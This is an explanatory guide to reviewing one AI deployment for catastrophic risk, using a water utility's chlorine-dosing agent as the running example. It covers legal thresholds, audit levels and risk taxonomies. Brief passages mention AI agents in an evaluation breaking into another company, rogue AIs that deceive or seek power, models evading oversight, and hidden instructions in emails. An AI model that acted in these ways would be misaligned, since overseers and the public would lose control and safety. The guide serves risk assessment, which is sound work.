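# Reviewing an AI deployment for societal-scale risk

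## What the review is and the concepts it uses

A societal-scale risk review is an assessment of whether one AI deployment could contribute to harm on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic loss or lasting damage to institutions. A deployment is one AI system that one institution uses for stated purposes, together with the system's tools, permissions, users and surroundings. A bank's customer chatbot is a deployment, and so is a coding agent that an AI company runs only for its own engineers. The developer is the organization that builds the underlying model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use, though sometimes the same company does both.

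The reviewer determines which categories of catastrophic risk the deployment touches, such as malicious use or loss of human control, which mitigations (technical, procedural or organizational measures against those risks) are actually in place, and how prone the institution is to accidents. The reviewer considers these together because a problem in one area can undermine another. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions gives little protection if the team that runs it switches it off whenever customers complain, and testing the filter alone would not reveal that habit.

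At the end the reviewer hands over four things:

- a map of the risk categories the deployment touches, with the route by which it touches each;
- a table of mitigations, each with a verification level (claimed, documented, operating or tested);
- a finding on the institution;
- a decision on whether the deployment may go ahead, and on what conditions.

### The vocabulary of risk

Most of the terms come from safety engineering and information security, and their meanings vary slightly between authors. An invented example helps clarify them. A water utility gives an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) access to the computers that set chlorine doses.

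| Term | Meaning | In the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of possible harm | The agent can send a wrong dosing command. |
| Exposure | The people, assets or systems within reach of the hazard | The plant supplies 400,000 residents. |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that lets the hazard do harm | No mechanical valve caps the dose, so a wrong command takes effect at once. |
| Likelihood | The chance that the harm occurs in a stated period | Engineers put the chance of a dangerous overdose at 1 in 1,000 a year. |
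| Severity | The size of the harm if it occurs | An overdose would seriously injure about 200 residents. |
| Inherent risk | The risk before the reviewer counts any mitigation | With no cap or alarm, the utility faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 200 injuries. |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the reviewer has counted the verified mitigations | A tested dose cap cuts the yearly chance to 1 in 50,000. |

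A reviewer looking for societal-scale harm has to keep likelihood and severity separate and look at severity first. Multiplying them is the simplest way to combine them, but it can give a catastrophe and a much smaller harm the same score. The utility's inherent risk is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2 expected serious injuries a year, and its residual risk is 0.004. A faulty stair that seriously injures one employee every five years also comes to 0.2 a year, though it is not a catastrophe.

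Reviewers often lack the numbers to multiply probability by consequences. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) advises organizations not to drop a scenario merely because they cannot yet measure its probability or its consequences, especially where the impact could be catastrophic. In ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, "risk" can mean a good or bad deviation from expectations. Barrett and colleagues use the word only for harm, and the review does the same.

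Exposure and residual risk are easy to misuse. Exposure is whoever and whatever the hazard can reach, while *organizational exposure* is how much an institution's structure, incentives, skills and culture make a serious accident more likely or slow its containment. At the utility, the exposure is the 400,000 residents, and the organizational exposure includes a plant manager who earns a bonus for fewer alarm calls. If a vendor promises a dose cap that nobody has checked, the residual risk is still the same as the inherent risk.

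### What counts as societal scale

The term "mass casualties" needs a numerical threshold, and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, provides one. The Act became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It calls a risk catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and if the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model could play a material part in "a single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

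That incident must also fit one of three descriptions:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The amending bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition, including the words "more than fifty people" (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, and enforcement starts on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. A separate clause in the bill excludes lost equity value from property damage, so a fall in a company's share price after an incident does not count toward the billion-dollar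 threshold.

California's statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its threshold of more than 50 people, so an incident that badly hurts 51 people and kills none is enough. The usual shorthand leaves out the injuries. For example, the comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the threshold as "50+ deaths".

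The figure of 50 is also a legislative choice that doesn't correspond to any natural boundary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the first version of the RAISE Act also used 100, for what it then called "critical harm". A 2026 paper on AI-enabled terrorism from Harvard's Belfer Center defined a major event as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the paper uses those thresholds because certain frontier AI laws do. Its use of 50 is therefore not independent evidence that 50 is the right threshold.

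Some research on catastrophic risk sets a much higher threshold, at one million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The death figure is 20,000 times the statutory one, but the money figure is only 100 times. The research threshold therefore equates one death with $100,000 of damage, whereas the statutes equate one casualty with about $20 million. A cyberattack that stops payments across a continent could thus pass $100 billion while killing very few people. It makes sense to use the statutory threshold to decide what enters the review and the research threshold to identify the worst pathways. A pathway is a stated chain from a trigger, through what the system can do and reach, to large-scale harm. The reviewer should record whether a pathway crosses a threshold by casualties or by money.

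The review uses the numbers from the statutory definition but not the rest of it, for three reasons. The phrase "a single incident" excludes harm that builds up slowly across millions of uses. The definition's list of three descriptions doesn't cover mass manipulation of voters. Both statutes also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, which would be an odd gap in a review of a federal agency's own deployment.

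In both statutes, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company's internal use of its own model falls under "use" instead. In the review, "deployment" also includes internal use.

Neither law gives a figure for lasting damage to institutions, so the reviewer has to argue that part of the definition in words, naming the institution, the function it would lose and how long recovery would take. Barrett and colleagues list effects on democratic institutions among the impacts an organization should look for, but they don't provide a way to measure them either.

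### Model evaluations and impact assessments

Developers already test their models, and many deployers already fill in impact assessments. The review uses both and replaces neither.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators use question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model) and human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who lack it. The result applies to the model wherever it runs, but the harm the model can do also depends on how it is deployed. Whether an agent can change the chlorine dose at a water utility, for example, depends on things the model's evaluator never sees, such as the utility's access lists and who is on shift overnight. A mediocre model with write access to a pump can do more harm than a model with alarming scores that five trained people use through a plain text box.

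Model evaluation and deployment review are less distinct than they used to be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires evaluators to at least match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. Evaluators can also support a result by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. These measures bring an evaluation closer to typical use, but a particular deployment may differ, so its reviewer uses the evaluation as evidence about the hazard and still has to establish the exposure and vulnerabilities on site.

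Impact assessments rightly examine a system in use, but they mostly cover harms other than societal-scale ones. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems, chiefly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess effects on fundamental rights before first use. Deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what specific harms those people face, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if the harms occur. For a system that screens benefit claims, an Article 27 assessment should catch wrongful refusals of disabled applicants, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether an intruder could use the system's credentials to halt payments nationwide.

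ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance on AI system impact assessment, is wider and covers effects on society as well as on individuals and groups. With effort, an assessor could extend it to catastrophes. Barrett and colleagues tried something similar some years earlier with the risk and impact assessments then available.

### Where the method comes from

Barrett and his co-authors, then all at UC Berkeley, wrote their guidance while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. They thought the framework prompted users to consider societal-scale risk but gave them little detailed help with catastrophic risks. Their guidance is text that an organization can add to its existing assessments, whether for a single development or deployment project or for a whole enterprise. It covers looking for unintended uses and misuses,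 accounting for catastrophic-risk factors in the assessment, considering human rights, and reporting risk factors and incidents.

The second of these matters most for the review. Barrett and colleagues took a five-level impact scale, from "very low" to "very high", almost unchanged from a NIST guide to information-security risk. Under "high" they added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

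- correlated failures, for instance when many essential services fail together;
- harms that accumulate or compound across a population;
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one;
- badly specified goals, such as a short-term metric that stands in for a long-term aim.

The factors are useful prompts, but the underlying scale is less useful here because the security guide's "high" can describe an event that kills one person or stops a single organization from performing a main function. A decision-maker cannot tell from a "high" rating whether the harm would be societal, so the reviewer also needs the numerical threshold.

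The review's third question draws mainly on *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which lists organizational risks as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, an AI race and rogue AIs. Dan Hendrycks also co-wrote the Berkeley guidance, which had left general governance to the NIST framework. The overview treats accidents inside developers and deployers as a danger in their own right and cites Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster as precedents. It was written for a wide audience and relies partly on illustrative stories. It makes a good case for asking the question but doesn't provide a tested instrument for answering it.

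The working order comes from the EU Code. The European Commission published the final version in 2025 as a voluntary way for model providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. A provider that signs the safety chapter commits itself to a full assessment in four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model and writes scenarios for each.
2. It analyses each risk, using model evaluations and other information, and estimates probability and severity in numbers or in words.
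3. It judges whether the risks are acceptable against criteria it has set in advance, with a safety margin for error.
4. If they are not acceptable, it puts mitigations in place and starts again from the first step.

The provider goes through all four before it places the model on the market, and again if the grounds for accepting the risk have materially weakened, for instance because the model has gained new tools or been involved in a near miss. In its documentation, the provider compares the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from a model whose full capabilities testers have drawn out. These are close to residual and inherent risk, respectively.

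The steps need one adjustment for a deployment. At step four, a provider can build a mitigation, but a deployer's reviewer more often has to check whether mitigations that someone else described in a contract or on a product page actually exist.

The Code also covers few organizations. According to its recitals, the safety chapter is relevant only for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", though providers should take foreseeable system architecture into account. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A hospital or grid operator that buys access to such a model has no commitments under the chapter. A company that runs its own model in its products is partly covered, since it must monitor the model inside those products.

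As of October 2026, no published standard appears to combine the three questions for a single deployment. The Code comes closest. It names risks, requires providers to test mitigations, and lists indicators of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns. But all of these provisions apply to the model and its provider. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks covering capability thresholds, mitigations, internal governance and internal use, but does not extend that duty to deployers. The Berkeley guidance covers deployers but does not examine how accident-prone they are.

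The review therefore combines several sources. It adapts its sequence from the Code, takes its impact factors from Barrett and colleagues, and follows Hendrycks and colleagues in its attention to the institution. It adds the four verification levels and the rule that only verified mitigations reduce the residual risk. The review has no official standing, and completing it does not by itself meet any duty under the EU AI Act or the two state laws.

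## Setting the boundary, the reviewer and the access

Reviewers can only find problems in what they examine, so the result of a review depends heavily on where the deployment's boundary is drawn, who the reviewer is and what the reviewer may see. The deployer usually proposes all three before the review starts. A utility that wants its agent running by spring has reasons to propose a narrow boundary, a friendly reviewer and access only to documents, even if nobody there intends to hide anything.

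### The deployment record

The review starts with a deployment record, which describes the system as it runs on a stated date. The table below lists the record's ten fields, filled in for the water utility's chlorine-dosing agent.

| Field | Why it matters | The water utility's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Test results apply to one version, and a vendor may replace it. | The agent runs on a commercial model's June release. The vendor can swap it at a week's notice. |
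| Instructions | The standing prompt shapes what the agent attempts. | The prompt asks for legal chlorine levels at the lowest cost. It tells the agent to get approval for any change above 10%. |
| Tools and permissions | These set the most the agent can do, whatever its prompt. | Its account can write any value to the dosing controller. It can also start and stop the pumps. |
| Data | False or hostile input can mislead the agent, and stored data can leak. | It reads sensors, maintenance logs and suppliers' emails. |
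| Users and their number | Any user may make a mistake or misuse the system, and scale multiplies a fault. | Six operators give it instructions, and 400,000 residents drink the water. |
| Autonomy | The further the agent goes without approval, the fewer mistakes a person can catch. | It works alone between shift changes, apart from the 10% rule. |
| Speed and reversibility | People need time to stop a harm, and they cannot undo some harms at all. | It can send a command every ten seconds. Treated water reaches the first homes in 40 minutes. |
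| Links to other systems and agents | A fault in one system can spread to the next. | A second agent orders chlorine on the basis of this one's forecasts. |
| Suppliers | Outside companies can change the system or fail. | The utility depends on a model vendor, a cloud host and the contractor that connected the controller. |
| Who can stop it | A stop procedure needs someone with authority on site. | The shift supervisor can cut its access. No supervisor works nights. |

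Some problems show up only when the reviewer reads several fields together. The agent can send 240 commands in the 40 minutes before badly dosed water reaches a home, so an operator who checks the readings once an hour could miss the whole episode. At night, an operator who did notice would have no authority to cut the agent's access. The 10% rule exists only in the prompt, and the controller will accept any value, so the rule isn't a reliable mitigation.

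A deployment's *affordances* are what it lets the model do through its tools, permissions, data and connections. The reviewer should check these on the live systems. In the utility's design document, the agent has access only to the dosing controller, but the list of accounts shows that the contractor reused an old account with rights over the pumps.

The deploying team should fill in the record, since it knows the system best, and the reviewer should check it. As a working rule, the boundary should include anything the system can change and anything that can change the system. It therefore includes the vendor's update process, even though another company runs it. If the reviewer cannot examine that process, the record should state that the reviewer took it on trust. The record should also list everything left outside the boundary and explain why.

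### The operational design domain

The reviewer also needs to know the conditions the system is meant to work in, which engineers call its operational design domain. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extended the idea to AI systems in general.

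Khlaaf argues that most assessors examine a model's general properties without asking where it will be used. This becomes unmanageable for a general-purpose model, because nobody can work through every possible use. Aviation regulators avoid the problem by approving a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf concludes that a model deployed in several fields needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

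She divides the operational design domain into five categories:

- the application or domain, such as health, finance or safety-critical infrastructure;
- users and agents, from end users to the people who labelled the training data;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm arises or spreads, such as input data, source code or an interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race;
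- assets, including data, computing power, money, people and physical property.

To list hazards, assessors first fix the application and the level of detail, such as the system's architecture or its daily operation. They then go through every category and subcategory, including those that seem harmless, and ask what hazards could arise when these interact. They record each hazard in a row with its source, its trigger, an entry for each category, its likely effects and a score that combines severity with likelihood. They then add mitigations, score the hazard again and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

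One of Khlaaf's example rows concerns an autonomous car. A calculation with too little numerical precision produces an invalid value, which carries through to the speed limit setting in the car's planning software and causes uncontrolled acceleration. The vector is the source code and the assets are the system's components. The protected-characteristics field is marked "not applicable", but the assessor still has to consider it.

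At the water utility, a reviewer who combines "input data" with "physical assets" would ask what the agent does when a chlorine sensor sticks at a low reading. Combining "interface" with people outside the company would lead the reviewer to ask whether someone could hide instructions in a supplier's email. The exercise also has to cover harm from a system that works as specified, which Khlaaf regards as the core of safety engineering. For example, the utility instructs the agent to keep chlorine at legal levels at the lowest cost. An agent that followed this instruction perfectly might hold the dose at the legal minimum through a heatwave, when chlorine decays faster in the pipes.

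The users category also helps reviewers work out who can stop the system. Khlaaf lists several roles, drawn from legal scholars, that a "human in the loop" may play. Some people are there to correct errors, some to slow the process down, and some mainly to be held accountable. The utility's night operator, who can watch the agent but not cut its access, is close to the last role.

Khlaaf's position paper gives illustrative examples but doesn't test whether assessors find more hazards with her categories than without them. She leaves estimating likelihood to other research. Like the NIST scale, her severity ratings don't separate a single death from societal-scale harm. Her five categories also have no field for autonomy, speed or reversibility, which the deployment record adds.

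### Abstraction errors

Even an accurate record can mislead if the reviewer draws too broad a conclusion from it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an *abstraction error*: someone examines one part of a system or company and treats the result as a judgement on the whole. The finding about the part can be perfectly correct. They describe four ways in which it happens:

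- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the flagship product and misses riskier systems elsewhere, such as previews for partners, versions for particular customers or internal tools with broader permissions.
- **Configuration drift.** The model stays the same but its surroundings change. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests can materially alter the risk.
- **Unsafe assembly.** Safe components can form an unsafe system, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of an agent that chains many tool calls. The opposite can also happen, because strong controls may keep a worrying model low-risk.
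- **Boundary mismatch.** A company secures its public interface well but leaves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. A review of one deployment could therefore make the error they describe. The reviewer can reduce this risk by limiting the conclusion to what the evidence covers, so that a favorable finding on a bank's chatbot is not treated as evidence about the bank's fraud-detection agent. The review also examines the institution separately, which covers some of what a single system would not show.

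A second difficulty is that any uncertainty about the vendor carries over to the water utility's review. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. Their paper covers companies that develop frontier models and leaves out those that only deploy them, but they do see a place for deployment-level assessments in high-risk settings, alongside audits of developers.

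### Internal use and test environments

Internal tools belong inside the boundary, though deployers may want to leave them out because customers don't use them. Staff tools often have wider permissions than public products, and a developer may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use. An outsider who tests only the public product will learn little about either.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. That includes the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes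 AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

The argument for including test environments is at least as strong. Testers often need a version of a model without its safeguards to find out the worst it could do, so the most dangerous version may run only in testing. If the test environment has a route to the internet or holds working passwords, a failure there can harm outsiders, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

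Test environments can also produce false reassurance. If the utility tests its agent on a simulator that rejects doses above the legal maximum, but the real controller accepts them, a clean result is little evidence of how the agent would behave at the plant. The reviewer should therefore fill in a separate deployment record for the test environment and compare it line by line with the record for the real deployment.

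### Choosing the reviewer

The people who built the deployment know the most about it. They can complete the record in days, know which alarms the operators ignore, and can fix some faults the same afternoon they find them. But their launch date depends on the outcome of the review. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams at AI developers to narrow their scope or sign off early. Even without pressure from above, members of a close team may keep their doubts to themselves.

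An internal audit department is further removed from the deployment. It often reports to the board, and it usually has building passes, access to records and time for follow-up questions. Brundage and colleagues still do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. That judgement is fair for outsiders, who have no reason to trust one branch of a company to report on another, but it is less decisive for the utility's own board. An internal auditor who reads the account list and notices the pump permission may be more useful to the board than an outside firm with three weeks and a folder of documents.

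An outside auditor has no stake in the launch and can compare practices across companies. But outsiders take longer to understand the site and see only what their contract allows.

A sensible division is for the deploying team to write the record and for internal audit to check it against the live systems. An outside auditor should then review any deployment that internal audit finds could plausibly cause harm above the statutory threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The utility's agent would need this outside review, since one bad command could affect 400,000 people.

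### The four AI Assurance Levels

An outside review can range from a few weeks with an ordinary user account to a permanent presence on site. To distinguish such reviews, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit provides and how much the auditors take on trust. They wrote the levels for frontier developers, so most of the access they list is to models.

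At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, the auditor examines one system through its programming interface, with access to several versions of the model and the ability to switch safety filters on and off. The company also provides the model's written reasoning, an overview of mitigations, an organization chart and written statements about training. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts some attacks and interviews key staff. These checks can expose an obvious gap in the documentation, but the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them and may not notice if staff ignore a documented procedure. Brundage and colleagues count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, among the first audits at this level.

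At **AAL-2, moderate assurance**, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The company gives partial access to the model's internals, along with samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, release decisions and past incidents. The auditor can remove every mitigation to examine it. They also repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model under examination is the one customers use, and interview staff from the safety, security, policy and product teams. The auditor still assumes that the samples represent the rest of the company and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

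**AAL-3 (high assurance)** gives the auditor full access to all the company's models and the right to examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring tracks the models, deployments and computing use over several years, which should expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Auditors still have to trust that the monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

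**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** is meant to hold up even against a well-resourced company that tries to cheat. It requires tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections and several audit teams that share no dependencies. One possible use is to verify an agreement on AI safety standards between the United States and China. The auditors assume only that nobody has invented an entirely new method of evasion and that well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw.

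| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasibility, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

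Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The dates also depend on conditions. AAL-2, for example, needed better ways to protect intellectual property and more standardized methods, so it may not be available even though mid-2026 has passed. A reviewer can count on AAL-1 today, but AAL-2 is realistic only where a developer will open its records and an auditor can show how it will handle them.

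A deployer can usually give a reviewer all its own logs and passwords, but not access to the inside of the vendor's model. The review should therefore state its level of assurance separately for the deployer's side and the supplier's side, and any conclusion that depends on both should take the lower level. For example, a reviewer can thoroughly test whether the controller rejects doses above the legal maximum, because the utility owns that equipment. Whether the agent ignores instructions hidden in emails depends on the vendor's model, and the reviewer may have little more than a sample of tests and the vendor's word as evidence.

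If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, an established practice in financial auditing. In this review, a mitigation that the deployer will not let anyone examine stays at the "claimed" level.

### The case for outside review, and the objections

The argument for outside review is that developers profit from a release while also deciding whether it is safe enough, and that they may overlook things a newcomer would notice. Brundage and colleagues point to the British and American government AI institutes, whose pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators relied heavily on the manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

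The evidence is only suggestive. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not exist yet, so nobody can show that it reduces accidents. Much of their case rests on comparisons with other industries, and those comparisons include Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals despite having outside auditors. Several co-authors also work for organizations that assess AI systems or could sell such services. None of this refutes the argument about conflicts of interest, but it means hiring an outsider is not enough without proper access and safeguards for independence.

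The audit requirement that Illinois legislators debated applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a developer at that threshold, a $1 million audit, roughly the starting price for AAL-2, would cost 0.2% of annual revenue. During the debate, however, Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called mandatory audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

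The objection is much stronger for deployers. The same $1 million would cost the water utility $2.50 for every resident it serves. The best solution is to share the expense. One credible audit of a vendor's model can serve all its customers, and each then pays only for a review of its own tools, permissions and procedures.

Confidentiality is harder to dismiss, because an auditor who can see model weights or details of weapons-related tests could leak them. Other industries handle comparable secrets. During a merger, for example, companies use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and by dividing the work so that no one sees everything.

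Newer techniques may let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, a software framework from OpenMined, but only on small systems outside production. Secure arrangements also protect the auditor's tests, since a company that sees the questions in advance can prepare its model for them.

Companies commonly choose and pay the auditors who judge them. A rule that payment must not depend on the result helps, but an auditor may still expect a harsh report to cost it the next contract. Financial auditors often limit their dependence on one client to 10% or 15% of annual fees, a limit that Brundage and colleagues think may be hard to meet when there are so few frontier developers. Many qualified experts also own shares in those companies. Their proposed safeguards include:

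- public disclosure of financial ties;
- waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies;
- a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit.

They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't make auditors directly dependent on the company they audit. Much of this problem will remain in Illinois, because developers there will hire their own auditors.

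The final objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. Once a measure becomes a requirement, companies may improve the measure without reducing the risk, and a checklist that takes years to revise will lag behind models that change in months. Industry critics in Illinois had nearly the opposite complaint. Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Later amendments clarified what qualifications auditors need and what an audit should include.

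Both complaints are partly valid, and fixing one can worsen the other. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting auditors choose their own tests and widen the scope as problems emerge. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US listed companies. Until such a body exists, a deployer can at least ask an auditor which tests the auditor designed and which the company supplied.

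### What the law requires

When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The duty applies to frontier-model developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with the disclosure duties in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act.

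The audits start in 2028 and check whether a developer complies with the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a developer with modest commitments may find the audit easier to pass. Legal summaries differ on whether the state will receive full audit reports. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) states that the emergency management agency and the attorney general will receive them, while Hunton describes the reports they receive as summarized and redacted. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

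Two provisions take effect a year earlier, on 1 January 2027. Developers must disclose information such as their ownership and points of contact each year, and the Act prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. A vendor's safety assurance will still count only as "claimed" in the review, but a false one could lead to a penalty.

The European Commission's power under the AI Act to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, but these powers don't oblige every provider to hire an auditor each year.

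As of 2 December 2026, US states were regulating AI in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The federal proposal most relevant to audits is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced on 23 July. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still make rules for deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

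One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a revised outline on 19 November under which more protective state laws would survive. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Whether future state audit laws survive therefore depends partly on wording that nobody outside the negotiations has seen.

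The Illinois Act does not require a water utility or hospital that only uses a frontier model to have its deployment audited. The Act will affect these organizations mainly through their contracts, and from 2028 they can ask a covered vendor for its published audit summary. Until then, they have to negotiate for evidence themselves. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers, restrict the permissions of AI systems and set up a way to suspend autonomous functions. The utility could begin by removing the agent's access to the pumps and giving someone on the night shift the authority to switch it off.

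## The main lists of risk categories compared

Once the boundary is fixed, the reviewer needs a list of the ways a deployment could contribute to a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had gathered 74 such lists by the end of 2025, with 1,725 entries in total. It groups the entries into 24 kinds of risk. The average list covered only 8 of these, the narrowest covered 1 and the broadest covered 20, so a reviewer who picks a list without comparing it with others may never look for most of the 24 kinds.

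The lists differ mainly in whether they sort risks by what causes them or by the harm that follows.

### Sorting by cause

Hendrycks and colleagues sort by cause and have only four headings:

- malicious use, an intentional cause, in which someone uses AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen or spread propaganda;
- an AI race, a structural cause, in which competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them;
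- organizational risks, an accidental cause, in which people inside an institution make a mistake, leak a model or ignore a warning;
- rogue AIs, an internal cause, in which a system pursues goals that nobody intended and may deceive people or seek power.

In one of their examples of an accident, OpenAI researchers were training a model to write uplifting text and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying the code. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

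The scheme is easy to remember, and each heading suggests a different remedy. A 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI uses a similar division into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). But four headings give little detail, and "malicious use" covers both a forged video and a pandemic.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, ask instead who is accountable for the technology and what they intended. Their taxonomy is a series of yes-or-no questions:

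1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the type is "willful indifference".
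5. Were they mainly acting for a state? The answer separates "state weaponization" from "criminal weaponization".

Each question splits the remaining cases in two, so every case falls into one of the six types. Critch and Russell took this idea from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. They also point out that completeness alone does not make a classification useful, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be complete.

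Their most useful type for a reviewer is diffusion of responsibility, which covers harm from many systems that nobody coordinates. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from several companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, although people later reversed the damage. A reviewer who examined only one of those algorithms might have found nothing wrong with it.

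The tree works less well for assigning blame in a deployment, because it relies on the creators' expectations and the deployer often didn't create the model. Oddly, it also puts a developer that publishes a frank account of the risks and then releases its model under "willful indifference", while one that never looked for risks goes under "worse than expected".

Slattery and colleagues record three facts about each risk rather than assigning it a single cause: the entity that causes it (a human, an AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). For the entity, "other" includes cases where humans and AI cause the harm together, which are common in practice.

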